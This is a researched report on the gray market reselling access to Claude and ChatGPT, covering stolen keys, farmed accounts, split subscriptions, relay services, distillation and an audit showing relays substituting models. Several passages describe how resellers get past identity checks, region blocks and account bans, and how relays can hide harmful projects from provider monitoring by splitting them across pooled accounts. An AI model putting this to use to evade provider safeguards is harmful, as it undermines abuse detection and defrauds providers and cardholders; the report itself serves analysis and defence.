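Unit 42 and Okta both recommend spending caps and short-lived credentials. Neither has measured how much these measures reduce losses, so the argument for them is based mostly on arithmetic.

That arithmetic is a fairly strong argument for a hard cap. If the Mexican team had capped its spending at $360 a month, twice its normal bill, it would have lost at most $360 instead of $82,000. A cap also makes the key less attractive to steal, because a relay that sells at half price can earn no more than $180 from it. But a thief who reaches the cap also cuts off the owner's service, and a cap works only if the thief cannot change it. Unit 42 reports that intruders who take over a developer's whole account can remove the billing limits and switch off the alerts. Owners have to set most caps themselves, and a small team that has never had a large bill has little reason to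 think of setting one. A low default limit would protect those owners too.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. At Brucato's worst-case rate, a stolen credential that expires after an hour could cost its owner at most $1,920. But malware that stays on the machine can steal the replacement credential. Chtatou also noted in early 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet offer a full equivalent of the temporary credentials on cloud platforms. Some providers let owners restrict a key to their own network addresses, which should prevent a relay elsewhere from using it.

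Leak scanning is the only measure with relevant data. The security company GitGuardian found that 64 percent of the secrets it had detected in 2022 still worked in 2026, according to the training firm AI CERTs. The figure covers passwords and keys of every kind, not just AI keys, but it suggests that leaked keys often stay active after they are detected. If a relay can start using a leaked key within minutes, a scanner that emails the owner overnight is too late, and the provider would have to cancel the key automatically.

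Browser makers have tried to protect saved logins. Google began encrypting sensitive browser data more strongly in 2024, but Okta reports that malware developers quickly found ways around it. A newer method ties a login session to one device, so a stolen copy does not work elsewhere. Chrome has supported this method on Windows since March 2026, but each website has to adopt it too.

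## Farmed accounts, borrowed identities and resold credits

Many resellers open accounts themselves, or buy them from people who do, instead of stealing keys. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes about six businesses in one Beijing office building that sell Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. Qian lists five cheap sources of such access: free trial credit, unused quota, educational and corporate discounts, subscriptions split among several customers, and fraudulent payment cards.

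### Free credit

AI companies give new customers free credit so that they can try a model before paying, and account farmers open accounts to collect this credit for resale. Anthropic's credit is worth $5, according to Qian, and relays often sell tokens at about 10 percent of the list price. A relay can therefore earn about 50 cents from a new account, so farming is profitable only if opening an account costs less than that.

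Cloud companies give away more. In July 2026 Amazon was offering new accounts $100 in credit that they could spend on AI models, and up to $100 more for completing certain tasks. Okta found a service that advertised these bonuses as the reason for its low prices. It pooled accounts that carried the credit and charged 5 to 15 percent of the official price for Claude. A configuration mistake revealed that the service had 881 users.

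Resellers also farm accounts at companies that build products on other developers' models. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) found accounts for consumer coding tools in the pools that supply relays. Even a customer-support chatbot can supply tokens if it answers questions on any topic. Lenhard first saw the problem as an engineer at a company that routes requests to AI models, where users opened accounts in bulk for the free credit. He now sells fraud protection, so he benefits if companies think the problem is large.

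Bonus farming is older than this market. In 2022 the security company Trend Micro warned that groups with rented phone numbers could create accounts in bulk and quickly cash in sign-up bonuses. A free account costs an ordinary software company almost nothing, but an AI company pays for computing every time someone uses one. Fortune (2026) reports that abuse of free tokens pushed one startup's cost of winning a customer to $500, and that some startups have stopped offering trials. Another AI company told the payments firm Stripe that only 4 percent of its trials led to a paid plan, according to an interview in the newsletter Every. At that rate a company needs 25 trials to gain one paying customer, so if each trial used $20 of computing (a hypothetical figure), each paying customer would also cost $500.

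Most of the figures on how common this is come from Stripe, which sells a fraud filter. Subscription Insider's *Stripe’s AI Commerce Launches Put New Pressure on Subscription Checkout* reports Stripe's estimate that one in six attempted sign-ups at the AI services it handles comes from a "bad actor". In the *Every* interview, Stripe said that about 7 percent of sign-ups come from people who repeatedly sign up for new credit. The two figures are compatible because the first covers attempts and every kind of abuse. In *How Stripe Radar helps prevent free trial abuse*, Lin and Wang found that Stripe's models detected 6.2 times as many abusive trials in February 2026 as in November 2025. That count covers all of Stripe's customers, not only AI companies, and detections also rise when a model gets better at recognising abuse.

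Some farmers sell accounts one at a time, which is riskier for the buyer. One seller offered Okta's researchers a "created" account at an AI video service for $40 and said, incorrectly, that the trial would turn into a paid membership. In *Код вне доступа*, an article for the newspaper Izvestia, Белый (2026) reported that people in Russia, where Anthropic does not operate, were paying more than the normal price for Claude accounts that might not work.

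### Splitting a subscription

A flat-rate subscriber pays the same amount for any level of use up to a cap. To measure how much use the caps allow, the research firm SemiAnalysis bought every paid OpenAI and Anthropic plan and ran long coding tasks on each until it reached its weekly limit, as Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* explains. SemiAnalysis then priced the tokens at API rates. In the June 2026 results, reported by TechSpot, a month's use was worth up to $14,000 on OpenAI's $200 plan (70 times its price) and about $8,000 on Anthropic's (40 times). For the cheaper plans, whose results Codesota (2026) lists, the ratio was between 20 and 35.

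Suppose a reseller buys the $200 Claude plan, gives each customer an hourly quota and manages to sell all $8,000 worth of tokens. Its break-even price is

$200 ÷ $8,000 = 2.5 percent of the list price

At 10 percent of the list price, the reseller takes in $800 a month, or about $27 a day. That covers the price of the plan in seven and a half days, so the reseller breaks even if roughly 13 percent of accounts are banned each day. A reseller who sells only a quarter of the tokens takes in $200 and needs the account to last the whole month to break even.

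An ordinary subscriber leaves much of the plan unused. Willison, who calls himself a moderately heavy user, calculated in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that 30 days of his coding would have cost $2,180 at API prices. That is about 11 times the $200 he paid for two $100 plans. By SemiAnalysis's measure, those plans could have supplied $5,500 worth of tokens, so even he used only about 40 percent of it.

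This gap, which people often call a subsidy, is measured against the list price of the tokens rather than the cost of serving them. Codesota points out that if $200 covers the cost of serving $14,000 worth of tokens, that cost is at most 1.4 percent of the list price. But OpenAI may instead lose money on subscribers who use their full allowance and recover it from people who rarely log in. In that case, a reseller does more damage than one heavy user, because it uses the full allowance of every plan it buys and brings in no light users to offset the loss. Either way, the reseller's profit comes from the difference between two prices for the same tokens.

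### Discounts, leftover quota and credit brokers

Qian mentions educational and corporate discounts but gives no prices for them. Providers charge universities and large customers less, so someone who qualifies can resell the access cheaply and still make a profit. Resellers may also use such discounts as a cover story. Lenhard found several websites that attributed their low prices to bulk purchasing, including one that took 40 percent off a whole series of OpenAI models. In his experience, providers are very unlikely to give such a discount to anyone but their top customers.

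Unused quota is cheap because it expires. Its owner has already paid for it, or got it free, and gains from selling it at any price. Startups probably hold a lot of it. According to Okta, Anthropic gives approved startups between $25,000 and $100,000 in credit, and Google offers AI startups up to $350,000. A founder with $100,000 in credit about to expire could sell it at 60 percent off and receive $40,000. The provider gave the credit away to win a future customer, and may lose revenue from the resale if the buyer would otherwise have paid full price.

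Founders have long swapped credits among themselves, but by August 2026 brokers had made a business of it. Lenhard (2026) writes in *Who Are the Token Brokers?* that he began looking into them after friends who ran startups told him strangers were emailing them about cheap tokens. One message a founder forwarded offered access to OpenAI and Claude for 40 to 50 percent below list price. Lenhard wrote to several brokers. His first two emails bounced, but the third reached a broker who moved the conversation to a chat app and said the account on offer could spend $100,000 a day. The broker would not hand over any keys. Instead, Lenhard would send his requests to the broker's server and pay once his usage reached a certain amount.

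Lenhard did not test the claim, and startup credits alone are unlikely to explain it. At $100,000 a day, Anthropic's largest startup grant would last one day and Google's three and a half. A month at that rate would take the equivalent of 30 maximum Anthropic grants. Many startups may have been selling to the same broker, or the broker may have had other sources. The figure could also have been the account's spending limit, which would not show how much credit was left.

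Lenhard also found online marketplaces where sellers offered credits at 30 to 80 percent off, Telegram channels with a few hundred subscribers each, and occasional Reddit posts, including one offering $10,000 in OpenAI credit that would expire in November. He estimates that "tens of millions" of credits, presumably meaning dollars, were for sale, but this is a rough guess, and the same credits may have appeared in more than one place.

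Okta investigated another service that attributed its prices to startup credit. An example in the service's documentation carried an identifier typical of Google's cloud platform, where customers can also use Claude. But when Okta tested the service, the answers lacked that identifier, so the service's actual source is uncertain. Like the service built on Amazon's bonuses, it had fewer than 1,000 users. Okta thinks the Chinese-language services are much larger.

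### Phone numbers, documents and faces

Someone who opens accounts in bulk needs a phone number for each one. In December 2025 the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index that tracks what vendors charge to receive the text message that confirms a new account. It covers more than 500 platforms. Over the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 for a Japanese number and $3.24 for an Australian one, but $0.26 for an American number, $0.10 for a British one and $0.08 for a Russian one. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial."

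Prices are this low partly because a vendor can use one SIM card for hundreds of platforms. It recovers the cost of the card from popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram, so almost everything it earns from the others is profit. The published prices are mostly for social networks, messaging apps and shops, and range from $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp. An AI account could cost more or less.

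Cheap numbers also fail more often. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. At $0.26 per attempt, including failures, a working account would cost $1.24 from the first vendor and at most $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Platforms can recognise many virtual numbers, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

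The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. Telecoms law can therefore make AI accounts more expensive to farm even if the AI company does nothing, but a country's law affects only its own numbers. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors withdrew Russian numbers in September 2025, but those operating from Russia kept selling numbers from other countries.

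Documents and faces are harder to supply than phone numbers. Qian reports that AI tools can now produce forged identity documents and video likenesses good enough to pass checks on major platforms. Where forgeries fail, agents travel to poorer countries in Africa or Latin America and recruit real people to complete the check in person. Qian bases this on informal conversations and desk research, so it is unclear how often this happens.

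There is an earlier case with a price attached. Worldcoin is a project that scans people's irises to establish that each user is a different human being. According to Qian, dealers obtained verified scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for under $30. An identity with a passport and a live selfie might cost more. But even $30 is enough to show which of the cheap sources could survive an identity check on every account:

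| Account | Reseller pays | Value at list price | Revenue at 10 percent of list | Left after buying a $30 identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Anthropic account with free credit | nothing | $5 | $0.50 | −$29.50 |
| New Amazon account with the basic bonus | nothing | $100 | $10 | −$20 |
| $200 Claude plan, fully used for a month | $200 | $8,000 | $800 | $570 |
| $200 ChatGPT plan, fully used for a month | $200 | $14,000 | $1,400 | $1,170 |

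A universal identity check at that price would make it pointless to farm small free credits but would hardly affect someone who splits large subscriptions, because the Claude plan would have to last only eight and a half days instead of seven and a half. Anthropic checks only some users, so a farmer may not need to buy an identity for every account.

The people whose identities are used face risks that last much longer than the account. Qian warns that a buyer can resell a harvested face to someone who wants to open a fraudulent bank account, invent an employment record or make a deepfake, and that the person it belongs to bears the legal and reputational consequences. People can't replace their face or irises the way they can a stolen password. Many of those recruited are poor, and they may have received much less than the $30 resale price. Nobody seems to have counted how many of them later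 suffered fraud of this kind.

### Fraudulent cards and their share of the supply

An account bought with someone else's card costs the reseller little more than the price of the card details. *The Token Arbitrage Economy*, by TrustDecision, another company that sells fraud protection, explains why such purchases suit thieves. A shop can often cancel a suspicious order before it sends the parcel, but an AI company has already provided the computing by the time the cardholder complains, and it must then return the money as well. According to Lenhard, some resellers use their own cards and dispute the charges afterwards, which has the same effect on the provider.

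The Next Web reported in August 2026 that a gang had used one British man's card details to buy more than £14,000 of Claude credits, in payments of £90 to £200. Anthropic said it had banned the user responsible and had no evidence that the card details came from its own systems. It is not publicly known whether the credits went to a relay. Other thieves have bought gift subscriptions. PYMNTS's *Gift Card Loophole Gives Hackers a New Way to Cash Out* describes a Claude subscriber on a $20 plan who found two $200 charges for gifts he had never bought. Gift codes are easy to resell on third-party marketplaces, as Tom's Guide's *Urgent Claude AI warning* notes, so a subscription bought with a stolen card could plausibly be sold to an ordinary buyer.

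The proportion of the resold supply that comes from payment fraud is unknown. Qian considers it difficult to verify and thinks fraudulent and relatively innocent suppliers probably share some infrastructure and staff. Because relays pool their accounts, customers cannot tell who paid for their tokens. One buyer, who described his experience on OpenAI's developer forum in April 2026, reportedly lost about $25,000 when providers banned the access he had bought.

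A relay's prices are only weak evidence of fraud. One that charges 10 percent of the list price could be supplying all its access from subscriptions it has paid for. Lenhard found one package that sold $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about $61. (He gives the rate as $0.13 per dollar of credit, but the figures work out at 0.13 yuan, or just under 2 cents.) The package sold for 1.8 percent of the list price, below the 2.5 percent a reseller would have to charge to break even on a fully used Claude plan. Stolen cards could explain that price, but so could free credit, a substituted model or the sale of customers' data.

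Providers are better placed to estimate the share, because they can compare the payments cardholders dispute with the accounts they close for reselling. Stripe's figures cannot replace this comparison because they count suspicious sign-ups, not the tokens those accounts later supply.

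## Relay services that resell blocked models

Sellers often use a relay to provide access from stolen keys, farmed accounts and split subscriptions. Someone in Shanghai who bought a Claude account would still have to connect through a permitted country and would need another account after every ban. A relay handles both problems and sells the customer an API that works much like the provider's own.

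### What happens to a request

The customer registers with the relay, pays, and gets a key that works only there. The customer's software then sends requests to the relay, each containing the name of a model, the conversation so far and any instructions or settings. The relay picks an account from its pool, forwards the request under that account's credentials and passes the answer back. It then deducts the cost from the customer's balance. According to Lenhard, the usual relay software calculates this cost by multiplying the usage by a factor the operator chooses.

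The connections on both sides of the relay are encrypted, but the relay must decrypt each request before forwarding it. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a test of 20 relays, points out that the operator can therefore read the request, change it or send it to a different model. Customers usually cannot check what the relay sent on.

The provider sees the account, the card that pays for it, the address of the server that contacted it and the text of the prompts. It does not see who wrote the prompts, which country they came from or how many people share the account. Chinese usage can therefore show up in other countries' statistics. Qian hints that this is why Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per head in April 2026, although a rich city with many technology companies might have ranked high anyway.

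Qian also argues that relays weaken safety monitoring. Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across many accounts, and once found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. A relay that spreads one customer's requests over its whole pool could hide such a pattern, especially if the customer had split a harmful project into harmless-looking steps. When a request does reach Claude, Anthropic still runs the model and applies its safeguards to the prompt, so Qian goes too far in writing that the relay operator, and not the provider, controls inference (the running of the model) for these customers. But Anthropic can no longer connect the prompt to a person or keep that person out after a ban.

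### How relays differ from lawful aggregators

Lawful aggregators such as OpenRouter also forward requests to other companies' models. The software does not distinguish them from relays either. Lenhard found that almost every relay he looked at runs on one of two open-source programs, which plenty of ordinary companies use to share their own accounts among staff. The differences are in how the business operates, and Zhang and colleagues set them out as follows:

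| | Documented channel | Shadow API |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the model | public | undisclosed |
| Credentials | the customer's own key with the provider | the middleman's key |
| Operator | a company that customers can verify | typically an individual |
| Business registration | yes | rarely disclosed |
| Terms of service and privacy policy | yes | often missing |
| Regions | only those the provider allows | gets around the restrictions |
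| Payment | company invoices | payments to an individual, often by Alipay or WeChat |

Zhang and colleagues classify a service as a shadow API based on its routes, credentials and regions. The other rows describe typical features of such services. Only one of the 17 shadow APIs the researchers identified had a valid company registration in China.

The credentials row alone is not enough to tell lawful aggregators from relay services. Qian describes lawful aggregators as working under enterprise agreements with the providers, so some of them presumably use accounts in their own name too. The distinction depends on whether the provider has agreed to the resale, and most providers refuse or set conditions. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, a November 2026 study of projects that repackage free AI access as an API, reports that 50 of the 62 services whose terms it covers restrict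 redistribution. Eleven of the other 12 prohibit something else that such a project might need to do, such as automating access or getting around usage limits.

Some services are harder to classify. Wu and colleagues bought access from the United States, through English-language sites that accept credit cards or PayPal. A reseller that sold only in permitted countries would not meet the definition of a shadow API, even if it hid the source of its access.

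### The supply chain

Most of what is publicly known about the trade's structure comes from three investigations. Qian's investigation, from May 2026, is based on informal conversations and desk research. Lenhard's, from June, began with a Chinese forum where operators openly discuss their methods, and Willison (2026) links to a single thread as its principal source. Lenhard also tracks the prices of 49 relays. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* followed in October. It is the original source for the count of six resellers in one Beijing office building, which came from one occupant.

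Later articles often draw on these three, so they add less confirmation than the same number of independent reports would. The Korean column *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, by 안 (2026), combines The Information's reporting with Qian's. 안 also discloses a business partnership in the Korean market with MiniMax, one of the Chinese AI companies that Anthropic has accused of distilling Claude.

The investigations divide the chain slightly differently but agree on the outline:

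- Account merchants register accounts in bulk or buy them from others. They rely on specialists who sell virtual payment cards, rent out foreign phone numbers or get through identity checks.
- Pool operators combine dozens or hundreds of accounts and keep track of each one's limits. When a provider flags an account they move its traffic to another, and they offer the whole pool through a single API.
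- Retail relays turn that API into a product, with a Chinese-language website, billing and customer support on WeChat. They compete mainly on price.
- Customers use the access themselves, build it into their own products or resell it. Some buy wholesale and repackage the access for individuals on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

Other people supply services to several of these layers. Qian mentions reverse engineers who study Anthropic's software to notice when its detection methods change. 안 describes businesses that replace a banned account within 24 hours. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), citing a South Korean newspaper, reports that some resellers now obtain enterprise agreements from Anthropic or Amazon through shell companies set up in the United States, the Middle East or Southeast Asia. Such an agreement could presumably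 supply much more access than a farmed account, and the customer would look like an ordinary foreign business.

There is also some evidence of specialisation that does not rely on insiders' accounts. One open-source relay program lists 26 commercial sponsors on its public page, where they advertise to relay operators. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that 15 of them sell model access through relays, seven sell residential proxies (connections that appear to come from someone's home) and two sell accounts.

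### Why the loss of one seller changes little

Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole chain and that most participants never deal with each other directly. Lenhard says many operators run both a pool and a relay, which is compatible with Qian's account because Qian allows for people who handle two stages.

If a provider closes every account in one pool, the relays that bought from that pool can easily switch to another because pools offer similar APIs. Their customers may notice only an interruption. If a retail relay closes instead, its customers can move to a competitor and the pool can sell to another shop. The people who supply accounts lose only one buyer. If a single company did all of this, closing it would remove the accounts, the technical staff and the shop together.

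Participants who rarely deal with each other can also tell an investigator little about one another. An account merchant may know which pool operators buy from it, but not which relays those pools supply or who the final customers are. A new operator can start with free software and rented servers, and Qian estimates that someone can set up a replacement within hours.

Individual relays still fail often. Four of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time the paper came out, leaving researchers whose projects depended on them without access. The market as a whole survives, but only as long as new accounts remain available at a price customers will pay. Switching account pools would not help if a provider could detect most pools at once, or if the cost of opening accounts rose sharply for everyone.

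### What relays charge

Qian reports that resellers usually charge 1 yuan for each dollar of official usage. At about 7 yuan to the dollar, that is a discount of about 86 percent, within her overall range of 70 to 90 percent.

Lenhard found much larger discounts. When he ranked his 49 relays by median discount, the cheapest had a median of 97.8 percent and the tenth cheapest 94.1 percent, so these ten typically charged between 2 and 6 cents for a dollar of official usage. The $3,333 package of Anthropic credit that he found for about $61 was cheaper still, at about $55 of official usage per dollar spent.

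Anthropic currently charges $40 for a million output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2. The same tokens would cost about $5.70 at Qian's rate and 88 cents at a 97.8 percent discount.

The two sets of figures do not necessarily conflict, because the ten cheapest relays are the bottom fifth of Lenhard's list and Qian was describing a typical price. Advertised discounts can also mislead, because a relay sets both the price per token and the number of tokens it bills for.

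Some relays charge as much as the official API or more. Zhang and colleagues found one that charged 9 percent more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, and another that charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the sample that Wu and colleagues tested, ten relays were cheaper than the official APIs, nine charged within 5 percent of the official price and one charged more. The researchers deliberately recruited both discounted and non-discounted relays, so the sample does not represent the whole market. Still, these prices suggest that some customers will pay full price for convenience, a payment method they can use or a model they cannot otherwise get.

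### How many relays there are

Markovic's article gives more than 80,000 relay servers in its headline and just over 10,800 in its summary. Both figures come from the security company Team Cymru. Its researchers confirmed 10,867 relays from eight days of internet scanning data, and the larger figure is the same count at a later date. Markovic does not explain how much of the increase came from new relays and how much from further searching, so the figures don't show that the market grew sevenfold.

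Both numbers count servers, so the number of sellers could be far below 80,000. One business can operate many servers, and a relay that moves to a new address could be counted twice. Of the first 10,867 servers, all but 58 ran one of two related programs. Someone who shares a subscription with a few friends could run the same software as a shop with thousands of customers.

Team Cymru's count probably misses other relays, though. Lenhard and Zhang and colleagues mostly found relays that ran on different programs from the two that dominate the count. The newer of those two turns flat-rate subscriptions into API access, which is closer to running a pool of accounts than to selling access to customers, though it can also bill individual users. So Team Cymru may have been counting a somewhat different layer of the market.

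According to 안, The Information estimates that there are thousands to tens of thousands of sellers. IANS gives only "tens of thousands". The wider range seems safer, given how little anyone has published on counting them.

Team Cymru's traffic data give a better idea of how much people use relays. Its researchers looked at a cluster of 304 relays on rented servers in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong sent these relays about 14 terabytes of data and received more than 7 terabytes back. That is an average of about 13 addresses per relay and a little over 400 megabytes sent per address per day. Typed prompts alone would not produce that much traffic, but coding tools send large amounts of a project's code with each request, and a whole office can share one address.

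The relays were also widely spread. Team Cymru found the first 10,867 on 457 networks. No hosting company had more than about 11 percent of them, so roughly nine in ten would remain even if the largest host removed all of its own.

### How customers pay

Most of the services that researchers describe take yuan through WeChat or Alipay, payment apps that nearly everyone in China uses. This removes one of the main obstacles for Chinese customers, who may not have a foreign credit card. The relay's suppliers must still pay the provider in a form it accepts. According to 안, some use payment cards that they top up with USDT, a cryptocurrency designed to keep the value of a dollar.

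Some relay services also accept cryptocurrency. *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (Chainalysis, 2026) reports a survey of 100 such services, 40 percent of which accepted it, mostly as stablecoins. The survey by Chainalysis, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, does not show how much of the services' income comes from these payments. A relay could accept stablecoins and still earn nearly all its income through Alipay. An investigator who traced only customers' crypto payments would miss at least the 60 services that did not accept cryptocurrency.

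Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets it suspects are linked to China rise above normal in the days after an American company releases a new model. It acknowledges that the data cannot confirm the cause. Curiosity is a plausible explanation, because IANS describes Chinese users as eager to test each new version of Claude. The same pattern could come from hobbyists adding a few dollars to their balances or from an AI company preparing to distil the model.

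The blocks on using Claude and ChatGPT in China are mainly the companies' own rules. Chainalysis instead attributes them to the American government and describes the relays as a way around US export controls. The distinction matters for payments because taking money for access that breaks a company's terms is different from taking money for an illegal export.

### Who buys, and why

Qian and Lenhard both describe a broad range of customers, including individual programmers who use coding tools such as Claude Code, small startups, companies that run internal work through a relay, and developers who build the models into their own products. According to IANS, scholars and engineers buy access because they prefer Claude to Chinese models for writing code.

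Academic use is the best measured, because researchers often publish their code. Among 2,113 papers with available code from two leading 2024 conferences, Zhang and colleagues found 92 projects that used language model APIs. Of these, 21 (23 percent) used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the same services and found 187 papers that used them. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of these papers. Most of the authors worked in places such as China, where the providers restrict access. This method detects only researchers who left the relay's address in public code, so the true share may be higher.

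Zhang and colleagues do not regard using a relay as misconduct in itself. Academics face pressure to publish, and a reviewer may well expect results from models that an author in Beijing cannot legally buy from the provider. Qian argues that Chinese laboratories, universities and hobbyists are short of capital and are increasingly drawn to relays to save money as well as to get access.

If so, lifting the region block would remove only part of the demand. Wu and colleagues found ten relays that undercut the official price and accepted customers in the United States, where nobody needs a relay to reach OpenAI or Anthropic. Okta mentions two other attractions: many sellers ask for no personal information, and some help customers whose accounts stop working. The anonymity would also suit someone who wanted to use a model for something harmful.

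AI companies are a smaller group of customers but may use far more. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) also named relays as one of the routes that Chinese companies use for distillation, and said that these companies switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one.

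Qian argues that Chinese laboratories are one group of customers in a much larger relay market that already existed, and that Anthropic and the White House have misread that market as something a few of the laboratories designed for distillation. Her account fits the evidence on academics and programmers, but it does not establish how much of the traffic comes from AI companies. An anonymous user on the forum that Lenhard read claimed, without evidence, that distillation was a trade worth billions of yuan and that some large players earned hundreds of thousands a day.

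Traffic data are also inconclusive. Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent data straight to Anthropic's API. These relays sent 58 times as much data as they received, which the researchers considered consistent with large-scale automated querying, though they could not read the prompts. But coding tools also send far more text than they get back, and a company that wanted to train a model on Claude's answers would probably want long ones, which would lower the ratio.

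### The position of the Chinese authorities

Most relays also break China's own registration rules for AI services, but the authorities have done little about it. Relays advertise on Taobao and take payment through WeChat and Alipay, and the government could order the Chinese companies that own these services to stop serving relays. Qian concludes that the government is not especially motivated to cut developers off from American models. Relays give Chinese programmers and researchers tools that the United States does not want them to have, at little or no cost to the state.

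Relays also send Chinese data abroad. On 8 June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a warning about them. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the ministry was concerned about leaks, the sale of private data and unauthorised cross-border transfers. The ministry said that some relays kept customers' data on their servers without adequate encryption. It acknowledged that some operators are legitimate and advised developers to choose authorised platforms. That advice is of limited use to developers who want Claude, because Anthropic does not sell it in mainland China.

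On 8 September, the American agencies published their advisory, which describes the distillation campaigns as "likely with Chinese government awareness". The next day, China's commerce ministry defended distillation as a technique that companies use worldwide, including in the United States, and threatened to respond if Washington used it as a pretext to act against Chinese firms.

Two weeks later, The Information reported that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, had questioned all seven companies that Anthropic named in a report on 10 September, then narrowed its inquiry to DeepSeek and Moonshot. Anthropic had accused those two of secretly forwarding their own customers' questions to Claude. According to Anthropic, the forwarded material included police records and footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. 안 infers that the commerce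 ministry was thinking about American capabilities coming into China, and the regulator about Chinese data going out.

The inquiry concerned AI companies, not relay operators, but ordinary relays also send their customers' data to an American company whenever they deliver a genuine American model, so the regulator would have similar grounds to act against them. When The Information published its report, officials had visited both companies and questioned staff but had not yet decided on any punishment.

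## What relay buyers receive and what happens to their data

Someone who buys access through a relay pays for a named model, but the operator chooses which model produces the text and can keep a copy of everything that passes through. The customer doesn't see which model was used or whether the data was kept. There is now good evidence about what a few relays deliver, but much less about what operators do with the data.

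### An audit of three relays

Much of that evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues at CISPA, a German cybersecurity research centre. They had found 17 services in the code of 187 research papers, and chose three to test, which they call A, E and H. They chose these three because they were popular and open to the public, and sold all the models the team wanted to test.

Between September and December 2025, researchers compared 24 endpoints (eight models on each of three relays) with the same models bought from their developers. Three of the models were from OpenAI, three from Google and two from DeepSeek. The researchers did not test any Claude model, the main product of the relays that Qian describes.

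Fingerprinting identifies a model by asking it a fixed set of questions and measuring how far its answers are from those of known models. The closest known model is the match, but that match may well be wrong if the distance is large.

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83 percent) matched a different model from the one on sale. Another three matched the right model but at an unusually large distance. Relay A failed on five of its eight models, H on four and E on two. The researchers tested the fingerprinting method on six endpoints they built themselves, half of them honest. It wrongly flagged the honest ones 3 percent of the time and missed substitutions 5 percent of the time. At a 3 percent false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11 mismatches.

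| Model on sale | Closest match | Relays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | A, E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open model | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | an older DeepSeek model | A |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the reasoning | A, H |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | H |
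| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | A, E |

In the last three rows, which cover four of the 11 failures, the match is a larger or newer model than the one on sale, which is odd if the motive was to save money. Fingerprinting may have confused closely related models, or the operator may have used whichever version was available. Zhang and colleagues count relay A's Gemini 2.0 Flash as a deceptive claim, partly because A charged about seven times Google's price for it. But Google charges more for 2.5 Flash than for 2.0 Flash, and A sold 2.5 Flash, labelled as such, for less. Customers who asked for 2.0 Flash overpaid, but they probably didn't get a worse model.

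The GPT-5 result is hard to believe, though it would be the most serious if it were right, because A charged OpenAI's full price and GLM-4-9B is free to download. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems that GPT-5 mostly solves, the two relays scored only 2 to 8 percentage points lower than OpenAI's own service. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size as GLM-4-9B, solved 3.33 percent of the problems when the researchers tested it. The fingerprints were also far from their match, at distances of 20.9 and 23.5, compared with 13.1 for the real GPT-5. The model behind these endpoints may have been missing from the researchers' list of 60, or the operators may have switched models between tests.

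Relay H's version of GPT-4o-mini is more convincing. H charged 9 percent more than OpenAI, but the answers matched those of Qwen2.5-7B. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93 percent and the real GPT-4o-mini 44.61 percent, so a customer with ordinary science questions would hardly notice the difference. The gap was wider on AIME, a math competition, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33 percent and GPT-4o-mini 14.44 percent.

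### The right model with the wrong answers

The audit's best-known result comes from MedQA, a set of questions styled on the American medical licensing exam. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent correctly through Google and about 37 percent through each relay. The researchers tested only three relays, and the fingerprint matched Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three, but Qian writes that they audited 17 and presents the result as an example of model swapping.

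Zhang and colleagues suspect that the operators switched off or cut back the model's "thinking", the reasoning it does before it answers, to save money. But the three relays scored within one percentage point of each other, and all three also lost 40 to 43 points on a legal test. Operators who made cost decisions independently would be unlikely to get such similar results. The relays may share a supplier, or a setting may work differently when a request goes through a relay. The researchers say performance data alone cannot establish the cause.

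Gemini 2.5 Flash also accounts for most of the average loss in the audit. Across the medical and legal tests, the relays scored an average of 15 to 17 points lower than the official services. Without Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average loss calculated from the question-by-question results is 3.2 points for relay A, 1.3 for E and 0.3 for H. With GPT-5-mini, relay A scored slightly higher on the medical questions than OpenAI's own service.

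An operator can connect customers to the real model and still sell them a poor version of it. Like Gemini 2.5 Flash, relay A's Gemini 2.5 Pro looked genuine but did badly. It scored 40 points lower than Google's on AIME, although its fingerprint was as close a match as Google's own. Its AIME answers also passed a statistical test of whether they came from the same distribution as the official ones, but its GPQA answers failed. Some endpoints, mostly for GPT models, produced answers of suspiciously uniform length, which could mean the answers were being cut off.

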